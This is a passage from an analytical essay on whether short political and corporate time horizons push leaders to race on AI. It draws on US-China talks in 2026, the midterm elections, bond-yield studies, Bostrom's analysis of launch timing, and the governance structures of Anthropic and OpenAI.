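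The announcements differed even on the name. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese statement quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both statements promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, but neither mentions dividing the benefits.

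The next day Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six technology chiefs signed a White House accord, the Associated Press reported. In it, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

In a speech on 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described what Washington wanted from the talks. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

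Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. According to China, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that neither side announced a major breakthrough. The two leaders planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

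In a speech in Shenzhen the same day, Trump rejected global AI rules, while Xi asked for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, Trump called the technology almost entirely positive and said its few negative aspects needed great care, but he opposed any "globalist" regulation that might suffocate it.

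None of these agreements requires either country to slow down. An incident channel has almost no downside and could be useful within days, so leaders should accept one whether they look ahead two years or fifty. Agreeing to one is good news for safety, but it is weak evidence of how patient leaders are.

American controls on chip exports are more revealing, because they make American companies lose sales now in order to weaken China later. A government that cared only about this year would probably have allowed the sales. On 16 November the United States announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. It took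 effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit, and China threatened countermeasures.

Trump seems more reluctant to confront China than some of his officials. US media reported that he had put off tougher chip limits, and he told reporters that nobody would want to insult China just before visiting. A leader with two years left may prefer farm sales and a friendly summit now to a larger AI lead in 2035. If so, his short horizon makes him more accommodating towards China, as short horizons did for the established powers in Edelstein's history. Impatience would then explain some of the cooperation better than it explains the race.

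### The November elections

If elections shorten horizons, they should push leaders towards whatever voters want before polling day. In 2026 many American voters wanted less AI. Two-thirds said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polling in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or a major factor in their decision.

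Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped them in key races. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts 12 competitive races that had a result by the next day and in which groups backed by the crypto and AI industries had spent money. The candidates they backed lost nine of these races. Across all 12, the groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

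These figures don't isolate the effect of AI, because a national swing towards Democrats would have defeated many Republicans anyway. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, report that a Republican senator lost in South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024, despite late support from an AI group. The two main AI funding networks also disagreed about regulation. Leading the Future, which favours light regulation, backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 won, but many of them were in safe seats. Public First, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei helped to fund, favours stricter rules, and ten of its 17 candidates won.

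Trump refused to slow AI development less than six weeks before this election. A president who cared mainly about the next vote might have announced at least a temporary limit on data centres. Trump cannot run again, so the unpopularity hurt his party instead. His conduct is therefore poor evidence that electoral pressure causes governments to race, and it fits the earlier finding that leaders in a final term fear voters less.

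The elections could push Congress towards restraint. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden quoted by NDTV Profit, expected members to fear angering voters more than they feared spending by pro-AI groups. But supporters of regulation need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so angry voters may change little before 2029.

The voters weren't necessarily more patient than the president. People can see the drawbacks of data centres near their homes, and a series of AI-enabled cyberattacks had made other harms feel immediate. Voters who oppose AI for these reasons might still refuse to make sacrifices for a treaty that protected abundance in 2045.

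### Five reasons to race

Leaders could also race for four reasons other than impatience. A leader might not believe that abundance will come. A leader who does believe in it might doubt that the rival would keep an agreement, fear losing a war to a country with better AI, or want to be first. These reasons usually occur together, but a leader with only one of them would respond differently to certain offers depending on which one it was. The table shows which offers each such leader would accept.

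| Offer | Impatient | Doubts abundance | Distrusts the rival | Fears military inferiority | Wants to be first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap channel for reporting incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Selling the rival older chips for money now | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Equal limits that nobody can check, with large trade gains this year | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Equal limits with inspectors, and gains in twenty years | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
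| The same inspected limits, with proof that abundance will come | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The governments have publicly agreed only to the kind of cooperation in the top row, which every leader would accept. The agreement to keep humans in military decisions is more ambitious, but neither side can easily check whether the other is complying. A leader who strongly distrusted the rival would therefore gain little from the agreement, but would also give up little by making the promise.

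Trump's remarks about chips are relevant to the second row. He told Fox News in November that the United States could let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. A purely impatient leader would sell them now, while one who feared any increase in China's military power would hesitate to sell them at all, unless their military value had faded by then. The plan fits best with wanting to stay ahead, because China could buy the chips only once America had better ones.

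His stated reason for resisting new guardrails in September, preserving American leadership, also concerned rank. But leaders choose such words for their audiences, and "leadership" could mean military superiority, a larger market share or national pride.

Distrust doesn't seem to fully explain American policy. Someone held back only by distrust would reject unverified promises but ask for inspections, whereas Trump objected to international regulation itself. This evidence is limited because he was talking about global rules, and a narrow treaty with China might appeal to him more. He may also think that nobody could verify limits on AI, and so see no point in asking for inspections.

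Fear of military inferiority is a better supported explanation. The 2025 National Security Strategy described AI as decisive for future military power, and chip controls slow a rival's military as well as its companies. This fear is hard to distinguish from a desire to be first while the United States is ahead, since both are reasons to keep the lead. The two motives would lead to different choices if China offered inspected limits that guaranteed equality, because a government could accept that offer if it feared only defeat but not if it wanted to be first.

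Disbelief in AI's largest gains is the hardest explanation to separate from impatience. The White House has promised Americans a golden age from AI, but politicians can make such promises without believing them, and they can expect strong growth without expecting anything like a 1,000-fold rise. Better evidence that abundance was coming would change a doubter's decision but not an impatient leader's. Evidence that it would arrive sooner would influence the impatient leader more than the doubter.

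Nobody has publicly made the offers in the last two rows, so we can't tell from the record how much impatience matters overall. American chip policy gives up sales now for an advantage later, so impatience isn't needed to explain it. If a lead would also determine how rivals divide the later wealth, patience might make no difference, as in the earlier example where the time weight cancelled out.

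### Does the leader without a term limit act more patiently?

China's government plans far ahead on AI. In 2017 it published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. These targets show that Chinese officials value results years away. But a government can also plan far ahead in order to win a race, so the targets are little evidence of whether officials would give up a lead to protect a shared gain.

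Xi also sounds more willing to cooperate than Trump. In Shenzhen he asked China and the United States to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump warned against regulation. But China has less access to the best chips, so an agreement that slowed both sides could help it catch up, and even an impatient Chinese leader might ask for one.

A fairer comparison would use an area where China has the advantage, such as the supply of critical minerals. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, then suspended the ban. The suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, and the wider trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. China has therefore allowed access to its minerals for short periods without giving up its advantage, much as Trump might let China have American chips only once they are out of date. A more patient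 government might do the same, since keeping the threat of a ban preserves its bargaining power for later.

Trump's timetable also constrains Xi. Trump told him in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", The Straits Times reports. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero called Trump "Xi's best option" and said China needed to stop the spiral of export controls. If Xi expects the next president to be tougher, he has a reason to seek agreements before 2029, however long he expects to stay in power himself.

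A known end date can also weaken cooperation before it arrives. In theory, if two sides both know which round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is the last, each will cheat in that round because no punishment can follow. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the first, so cooperation never starts. A successor who might continue the relationship prevents this complete collapse, but Trump's remark ties the friendship to two men rather than to their governments. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes George Chen, a consultant, who expected the two sides to start with farm trade because it is relatively easy and could build trust.

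Neither Xi nor Trump has so far made a large immediate sacrifice, such as admitting foreign inspectors to his country's data centres, for a distant shared benefit. Comparing the two would provide weak evidence even if their conduct differed more, because they also differ in age, political system and position in the race. The earlier statistics also give no reason to expect restraint from secure leaders, who started more international crises than insecure ones.

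### Do investors expect abundance?

If investors with money at stake don't expect abundance from AI soon, a leader who ignores that prospect may share their forecast rather than be impatient. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) looks for investors' beliefs about AI in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save today, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. People who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save. Real interest rates should therefore rise if investors expect either outcome. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made an earlier version of this argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either AI this powerful was unlikely within that time or markets were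 badly underestimating it.

In a standard model, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus the expected growth of their consumption. With impatience at 1% a year and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. The table shows the model's yield on a 30-year bond if investors think there is some chance that growth will jump to 20% after ten years and stay there.

| Chance of the jump in growth | 30-year real yield |
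|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
| Certain | 15.0% |

Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think explosive growth is likely. They are much weaker evidence that investors dismiss it, because a one in ten chance of it would add only about a third of a percentage point to rates, and many other influences could hide an effect that small. Investors can also be short-sighted. Someone who thinks long-term rates are too low can bet on a rise, but may have to wait years to be proved right.

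In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) tracked the yields on US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The theory of Chow and colleagues implies that yields should rise if a better model makes investors expect abundance sooner.

Instead, yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began before the release, perhaps because companies had already shown some models to outsiders. Andrews and Farboodi also found that the declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their date for general AI earlier.

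Chance is an unlikely explanation. Andrews and Farboodi compared the result with results from randomly chosen dates in the same years, and checked that it did not depend on any one, two or three releases. They also controlled for economic surprises and other news. The pattern held, although it was not statistically significant in every check.

It is much harder to say what investors had learned. In the simplest model, the average release lowered the consumption growth they expected by about 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.098 points. If all 30 declines had been permanent and had reflected lower growth expectations, expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 points in three years. It seems unlikely that improvements in AI made investors that pessimistic about growth.

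Alternatively, investors may expect the gains to go to a few people. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls close to zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that good news about AI could shift wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The households whose demand sets the price of safe bonds would then expect to consume less, even as the economy grew faster. The gains could also go to wealthy people who save most of what they earn, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

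*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up study, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones. One possible explanation is that investors expected open models to spread AI's gains more widely, which would give them less reason to save. Open models could also have changed expectations about risk or competition.

Bond prices are therefore consistent with a leader doubting that AI will bring abundance, and also with a leader believing it will. The fall in yields suggests that investors take large effects from AI seriously, but not that they expect everyone to share in the wealth. A leader would need to believe the wealth will be shared before giving up a lead to protect it.

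### Fewer years left, and more reason to hurry

So far, a short horizon has meant caring less about a distant payoff. But people with few years left may also want the payoff sooner. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom analyses when to launch superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, if only the interests of people alive today count. He compares the choice to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

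In his simplest case, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it works, it cures ageing and they live for another 1,400 years on average, which is how long people would last if they always had a healthy 20-year-old's risk of death. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching now raises life expectancy as long as the chance of disaster, x, satisfies:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

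This holds for any x below about 97%. That high threshold comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching. A more realistic choice is how long to wait while researchers make AI safer, and that choice depends partly on age.

Suppose launching AI today carries a 20% chance of disaster, and another year of safety work would reduce it to 17%. An average person in Bostrom's model has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year. Waiting gives this person a 0.975 × 0.83 = 81% chance of reaching the long life, compared with 80% for launching now, so waiting is better. An 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying that year would have only a 0.94 × 0.83 = 78% chance by waiting, so launching now is better. The older person is in more of a hurry because they are more likely to die during the wait, even though they care just as much about the distant future.

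Impatience in the usual sense, giving less weight to benefits that come later, might make a leader want AI either sooner or later, depending on what they hope to get from it. If AI only adds years to the end of life, discounting favours a later launch, because the danger is immediate and most of the benefit is centuries away. If AI also makes life much better from the day it arrives, discounting can favour an earlier launch.

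Bostrom makes clear that his conclusion depends heavily on leaving out future generations. Anyone who counts the people who might live after us would accept a much longer delay to prevent extinction. He also notes that old people may care about their grandchildren, who have more time to wait, and that younger people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who was 58 when he replied to the paper, calls its support for faster AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*).

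Trump and Xi are both old enough for this motive to matter, but their governments' behavior shows little sign of it. An old leader who wanted superintelligence for the medicine it could bring would care more about when it arrived than about which country built it. Such a leader would welcome a rival's fast progress and have little reason to deny that rival chips. The motive could help explain Trump's refusal to slow down American companies, but not his government's efforts to slow down Chinese ones.

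Even an impatient leader could accept a short delay at the right moment. Bostrom thinks safety work will go fastest just after developers have a system that is ready to launch, because researchers can then test the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build such a system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before launching it. If six months of safety work during the pause cut the chance of disaster from 20% to 15%, the 80-year-old's chance of reaching the long life would rise from 80% to about 82%, even after allowing for a 3% risk of dying during the pause.

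## What lengthens a decision-maker's horizon, and does it work?

A leader may neglect AI abundance because they are impatient, fear losing their post, do not care what happens after they leave it, or have not looked that far ahead. Governments and companies have tried many ways to make leaders think longer term, but most of these methods address only one of these causes, so a method that works on one leader may do nothing for another.

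### Committees and commissioners for the future

Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members come from both government and opposition parties. Once per parliamentary term, the government sends parliament a report on the country's long-term prospects, and the committee responds. This process prompts politicians to look ahead, which might help them as listing the reasons to wait helped people in Weber and Johnson's experiment. But the committee doesn't normally examine bills or decide the budget, so its members can discuss 2050 without giving anything up. Its long survival is therefore little evidence that it has changed what Finnish governments do.

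A 2015 Welsh law requires public bodies to consider the needs of later generations and created a Future Generations Commissioner with a seven-year term. A public body must follow the commissioner's recommendations or publish its reasons for refusing, but the commissioner can't block a decision.

It's hard to tell how much the law contributed to its best-known success. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed a £1.4 billion motorway near Newport, and in 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it against the advice of a planning inspector. He said that Wales couldn't afford the road, and that he would have rejected it anyway because of the damage to the environment. The law may have strengthened the environmental case, but the cost already gave the government a reason to cancel. Public bodies also can't easily plan for 2050 if they learn their budgets a year at a time, and in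 2021 a committee of the Welsh parliament named short-term funding as one of the obstacles to implementing the law.

Two offices with more power to interfere were later abolished or weakened. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a Commissioner for Future Generations who could delay bills by asking for time to examine them. Parliament didn't replace him when his term ended in 2006, and later abolished the post. In 2008 Hungary's parliament elected an ombudsman for future generations who could investigate complaints and challenge decisions that threatened the environment. A reform that took effect in 2012 reduced the ombudsman to a deputy in a general human rights office.

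Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a sitting government has a reason to get rid of a body that can impose burdens on it. An office with the power to delay an AI programme would be in the same danger, especially if a rival country seemed close behind.

### Agencies and treaties that outlast leaders

Politicians can also hand a decision to officials who are harder to remove. The usual model is the central bank. Many countries let central bankers with long, fixed terms set interest rates, so that governments can't make credit cheap just before an election. Governors of the US Federal Reserve can serve for 14 years and don't have to win votes, so their survival rate (s) is high.

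In a 1993 paper, the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared rich countries from the 1950s to the 1980s and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation on average, with no clear difference in growth or unemployment. Public opinion may explain part of the link, because a country whose voters hate inflation, such as Germany, is likely to choose both an independent bank and low inflation.

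A central bank's independence also lasts only as long as politicians respect it. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, dismissed three central bank governors in less than two years while calling for lower interest rates, and inflation later passed 85%.

An independent AI agency would have a harder job than a central bank. Statisticians publish inflation figures every month, so people can see whether the bank is failing, but nobody can measure whether delaying a model has made abundance more likely. Also, most voters want low inflation, whereas governments disagree about whether to race at all, and an agency can't settle that question for them.

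International institutions can make an agreement more likely to survive a change of leader, which makes its distant payoff more likely to arrive, though they don't make any leader more patient or more secure. Suppose an AI agreement has to survive five changes of government before it produces its gains. If each new government has a 20% chance of abandoning it, the agreement has a 33% chance of lasting. If an institution cuts that risk to 5% by making the agreement harder to leave, the chance rises to 77%. Today's leader would then value the agreement more than twice as highly without discounting the future any less.

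The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an encouraging example. Governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, even though the layer will not recover until at least the middle of this century. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and members later created a fund to help poorer countries comply. But substitutes for the chemicals were fairly cheap, and nobody could gain military power by cheating.

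The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a closer comparison for AI. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits, yet President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018. The inspectors' agency outlasted the leaders who made the deal but couldn't make their successors keep it.

### Long-term pay

Companies can lengthen an executive's horizon by paying in shares that the executive cannot sell for several years, or until after leaving. The executive then has a personal stake in the company's later value. This raises the legacy weight (k) in the weight formula, though only for the company's own gains. It also reduces the fraction of shares that the executive is about to sell, and in Stein's model that fraction drives short-termism.

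In *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (2017), the management researchers Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal studied about 800 shareholder proposals for long-term executive pay at American companies. They compared companies where a proposal narrowly passed with those where one narrowly failed. These companies should otherwise be similar, so later differences between them are probably due to the vote. On the day of the vote, a narrow pass raised the share price by about 1.1% compared with a narrow failure. Companies that narrowly passed a proposal later improved their operating performance and invested more in innovation and in relations with employees and other stakeholders.

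This design deals well with the problem that companies that are already patient may be more likely to choose long-term pay, but it provides less evidence about companies whose shareholders were not closely divided. Delaying pay can also postpone short-term pressure rather than remove it, since Edmans and colleagues found that investment slowed when executives' shares were about to vest. An AI executive whose wealth depends on the share price in 2040 also has a reason to want the company to capture much of the gains from AI, which could make the AI race worse.

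### Unequal votes and public benefit status

Shares with unequal votes protect managers from removal. Founders keep shares that carry many votes and sell shares that carry few, so outside investors can't outvote them. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that companies with unequal votes tended to be worth more than similar companies when they listed, but lost this advantage in the following years. Investors may value a founder's freedom most while the founder's original idea is still succeeding. Other research found that executives were paid more and made worse acquisitions when insiders' share of votes greatly exceeded their share of ownership.

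Some of the people racing hardest on AI already have this protection. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control a majority at its parent company, Alphabet. Zuckerberg kept investing in virtual reality while losing tens of billions of dollars on it, so he can clearly ignore short-term complaints from investors. Voting control hasn't led him or Google's founders to stay out of the AI race.

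A company can also change its legal purpose by becoming a public benefit corporation. In Delaware, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This changes whose gains directors count, but doesn't by itself make them look further ahead. The duty is also hard to enforce, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for breaching it.

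The French food company Danone adopted a similar status in June 2020 with almost unanimous support from its shareholders. The status did not protect Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had championed it. The board removed him nine months later, after some investors complained about the company's results.

### Fewer financial reports

In Stein's model, managers sacrifice long-term value because investors forecast later earnings from current ones. If companies reported less often, managers might worry less about a few bad months. This can be tested in the United States, where companies began reporting more often at different times. The national requirement went from annual to half-yearly reports in 1955 and to quarterly reports in 1970, but some stock exchanges required quarterly reports earlier.

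*Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) compared companies that had to report more often with others whose reporting didn't change in the same period. More frequent reporting reduced investment in fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, by about 1.5% to 1.9% of a company's total assets, and the effect lasted at least five years.

The decline in investment under frequent reporting fits short-termism better than it fits the removal of wasteful spending. Cutting waste should have raised productivity, but productivity and sales growth fell afterwards. The decline was also concentrated in industries where investments take longer to pay off, and Kraft and colleagues found no similar decline in short-term assets such as inventories.

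Newer evidence comes from Britain, which began to require quarterly statements in 2007 and stopped in 2014. *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2019) found that neither change had much effect on investment, including research spending. The British statements were less demanding than American ones and didn't have to give sales or earnings. This may explain part of the difference in results, but the paper also found no effect among companies that did publish those figures.

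By October 2016 only 45 companies, or 9% of the sample, had used the freedom to report less, and they were more likely to lose coverage from analysts. Companies had also created short-term targets in other ways. The share that published forecasts of their own annual sales or earnings rose from 28% in 2005 to 50% in 2010.

One theoretical model that Kraft and colleagues discuss helps explain this. Managers might all prefer to disclose less, but they can't credibly commit to doing so. A company will want to announce a good quarter, and investors will then suspect the companies that stay quiet.

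This is a problem for the current American proposal, which would only make half-yearly reporting optional. On 5 May 2026 the US stock market regulator, the SEC (2026), proposed letting public companies file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones, alongside their annual report. Companies would choose each year and couldn't switch partway through, according to The National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026). The proposal doesn't change Nasdaq's own rule requiring quarterly figures.

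The plan was still a proposal in December 2026. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), a law firm's commentary dated 23 November, says final rules are likely in early 2027 but warns that such changes may not survive the next change of president. A company deciding whether to plan around the rule therefore also has to discount it for the chance that it won't last.

Opposition has been strong. The campaign group Keep It Quarterly claims in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) that the SEC received more than 200,000 comments and that 99% opposed the plan. A campaign can organise comments, so these figures are weak evidence of what investors in general think. But the CFA Institute, a professional body, surveyed 2,500 analysts and portfolio managers and found strong support for keeping mandatory quarterly reports. Four Wharton professors argue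 in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

Even if the SEC adopts the rule, it may not affect AI developers much. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* expects most large and mid-sized companies to keep reporting quarterly, partly because investors expect it and loan contracts often require it. The Legal 500's *What Public Companies Need To Know* (2026) reports that speakers at an October conference said companies that regularly raise money may still need quarterly figures. Anthropic is large and will probably need to raise more money, so both points apply to it.

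### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic?

Anthropic designed its voting structure to protect its leaders from investors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes five classes of shares in Anthropic's prospectus, and The Tech Portal reports how those classes divided control on the day the company listed.

| Who holds the shares | What they control | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
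| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | Dismiss the chief executive directly, or vote on most other matters |
| The seven co-founders (Class F) | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors | Choose a majority of the board |
| Other employees (Class E) | Votes on a few matters | Vote on general matters |
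| Business partners (Class N) | No general votes | Vote, except where the law requires it |
| Public investors (Class A) | One vote per share | Outvote the founders or the trust |

The members of Anthropic's trust should have no financial interest in the company. They could remove the chief executive, Dario Amodei, by electing directors who would dismiss him. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees support them. He expects the founders to run the company for a long time and the trust to take over only once enough of them have left. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

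The founders can keep this control with very little money at stake. Mint reports that four of the seven can decide any ordinary matter and that each can sell or give away 98% of their shares before losing their vote. At the listing price, if all seven did so, they would together own about 0.25% of the company while casting 50.1% of the votes. They would then have less reason to care about a fall in the share price, and also less financial reason to care about the company's distant profits.

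According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board will split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms after most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, so no single annual vote could replace most of the board. If someone outside the trust gained control of the trust's share, directors would still have to follow the rules on Anthropic's public purpose.

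The prospectus also describes a way to share some of the gains. Anthropic has issued shares to a subsidiary with a public benefit purpose, which holds just under 5% of the company. Each time the share price rises by 50%, the board may add up to another 2%. If each addition is 2% of the whole company, a tenfold rise in the price would allow five additions, for a total of almost 15%. This could tie part of Anthropic's success to the public's, but the additions are optional and Anthropic owns the subsidiary.

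These arrangements protect Anthropic's leaders from investors but not from rivals. The trust, which has existed since 2023, didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge in February 2026. Leaders who feared falling behind could have made that choice just as easily if their positions were secure.

### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

Events at OpenAI in November 2023 tested how well such protections work. The board, which had no legal duty to make money for shareholders, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff brought him back five days later. Two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him then resigned.

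The directors had the formal power to act, but the company depended on people who could leave or stop funding it. Many of OpenAI's staff also owned valuable shares, so they would lose money if the company collapsed. We can't tell from this case whether the board was right, because its public explanation was brief and concerned trust in Altman rather than a particular product.

Anthropic's top lawyer, Brian Israel, told worried customers and investors that what had happened at OpenAI couldn't happen at Anthropic. Anthropic's founders have a formal way to resist the trust's decisions. But if Mowshowitz is right that employees can help them overrule those decisions, Anthropic's rules provide for the kind of alliance that defeated OpenAI's board. The trust's directors would also need employees to keep building the models and investors to keep paying for the computers.

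Since OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has had the power to appoint and remove the directors of the company that runs the business. The foundation held about 26% of the shares at the time of the change, slightly less than Microsoft, so its control comes from special rights, not majority ownership. The foundation's safety committee can block a model's release. Agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California require directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns when they decide on safety.

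The foundation will also receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. That gives it a direct stake in the distant future, which few boards have. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and they may be reluctant to overrule decisions they approved there.

### Security without concern for others

The main objection to protecting leaders from removal is that security doesn't make them value gains that go to other people. A founder whom nobody can remove can ignore the public as easily as this quarter's profits.

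In the earlier example of a $5 billion year of testing, even a perfectly patient developer skipped the testing because almost all of the benefit went to others, so greater security would not have changed its decision. But it would go ahead if it cared a little about others, valuing a dollar they gained at just over 4 cents. A developer with an annual discount factor of 0.95 would need to value that dollar at about 13 cents if the gains were 20 years away.

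The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan studied American companies after states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Managers paid their workers more, closed fewer old factories and built fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell. They seem to have used their security to avoid difficult decisions rather than invest in the future. If the heads of AI firms responded the same way, they might at least develop AI more slowly, but the founders of these firms don't appear to want an easier life.

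Secure control also removes a way of correcting mistakes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. Meta had for years resisted shareholders' attempts to raise the issue at its annual meetings, and Zuckerberg's votes kept them from forcing a change. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem in its prospectus, that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

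Defenders of these structures reply that security from removal lets leaders who already care about the public act on that concern. Without it, investors can replace them, as they helped to do at Danone. Shareholders also can't be relied on to protect the public, because they bear the cost of restraint while most of the benefit goes to others. Anthropic's draft filing said its decisions might conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". The company claims the right to give up long-term profits as well as immediate ones, which goes further than patiently forgoing profits now for larger profits later.

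This is a good answer to the complaint that shareholders have lost power, but someone still needs to check the founders. Anthropic's trust could do so only if it were willing to confront them and able to win. Until then, the protection depends on the founders' intentions, which outsiders can't verify and which may change as the company grows richer.

Some companies limit this risk by ending their founders' extra votes after a fixed number of years. Investors can then remove a founder who has used the protection badly. But a founder whose control ends in two years has much the same incentives as a president near the end of a term. If abundance is still ten years away, the founder may again prefer a lead now to waiting for it.
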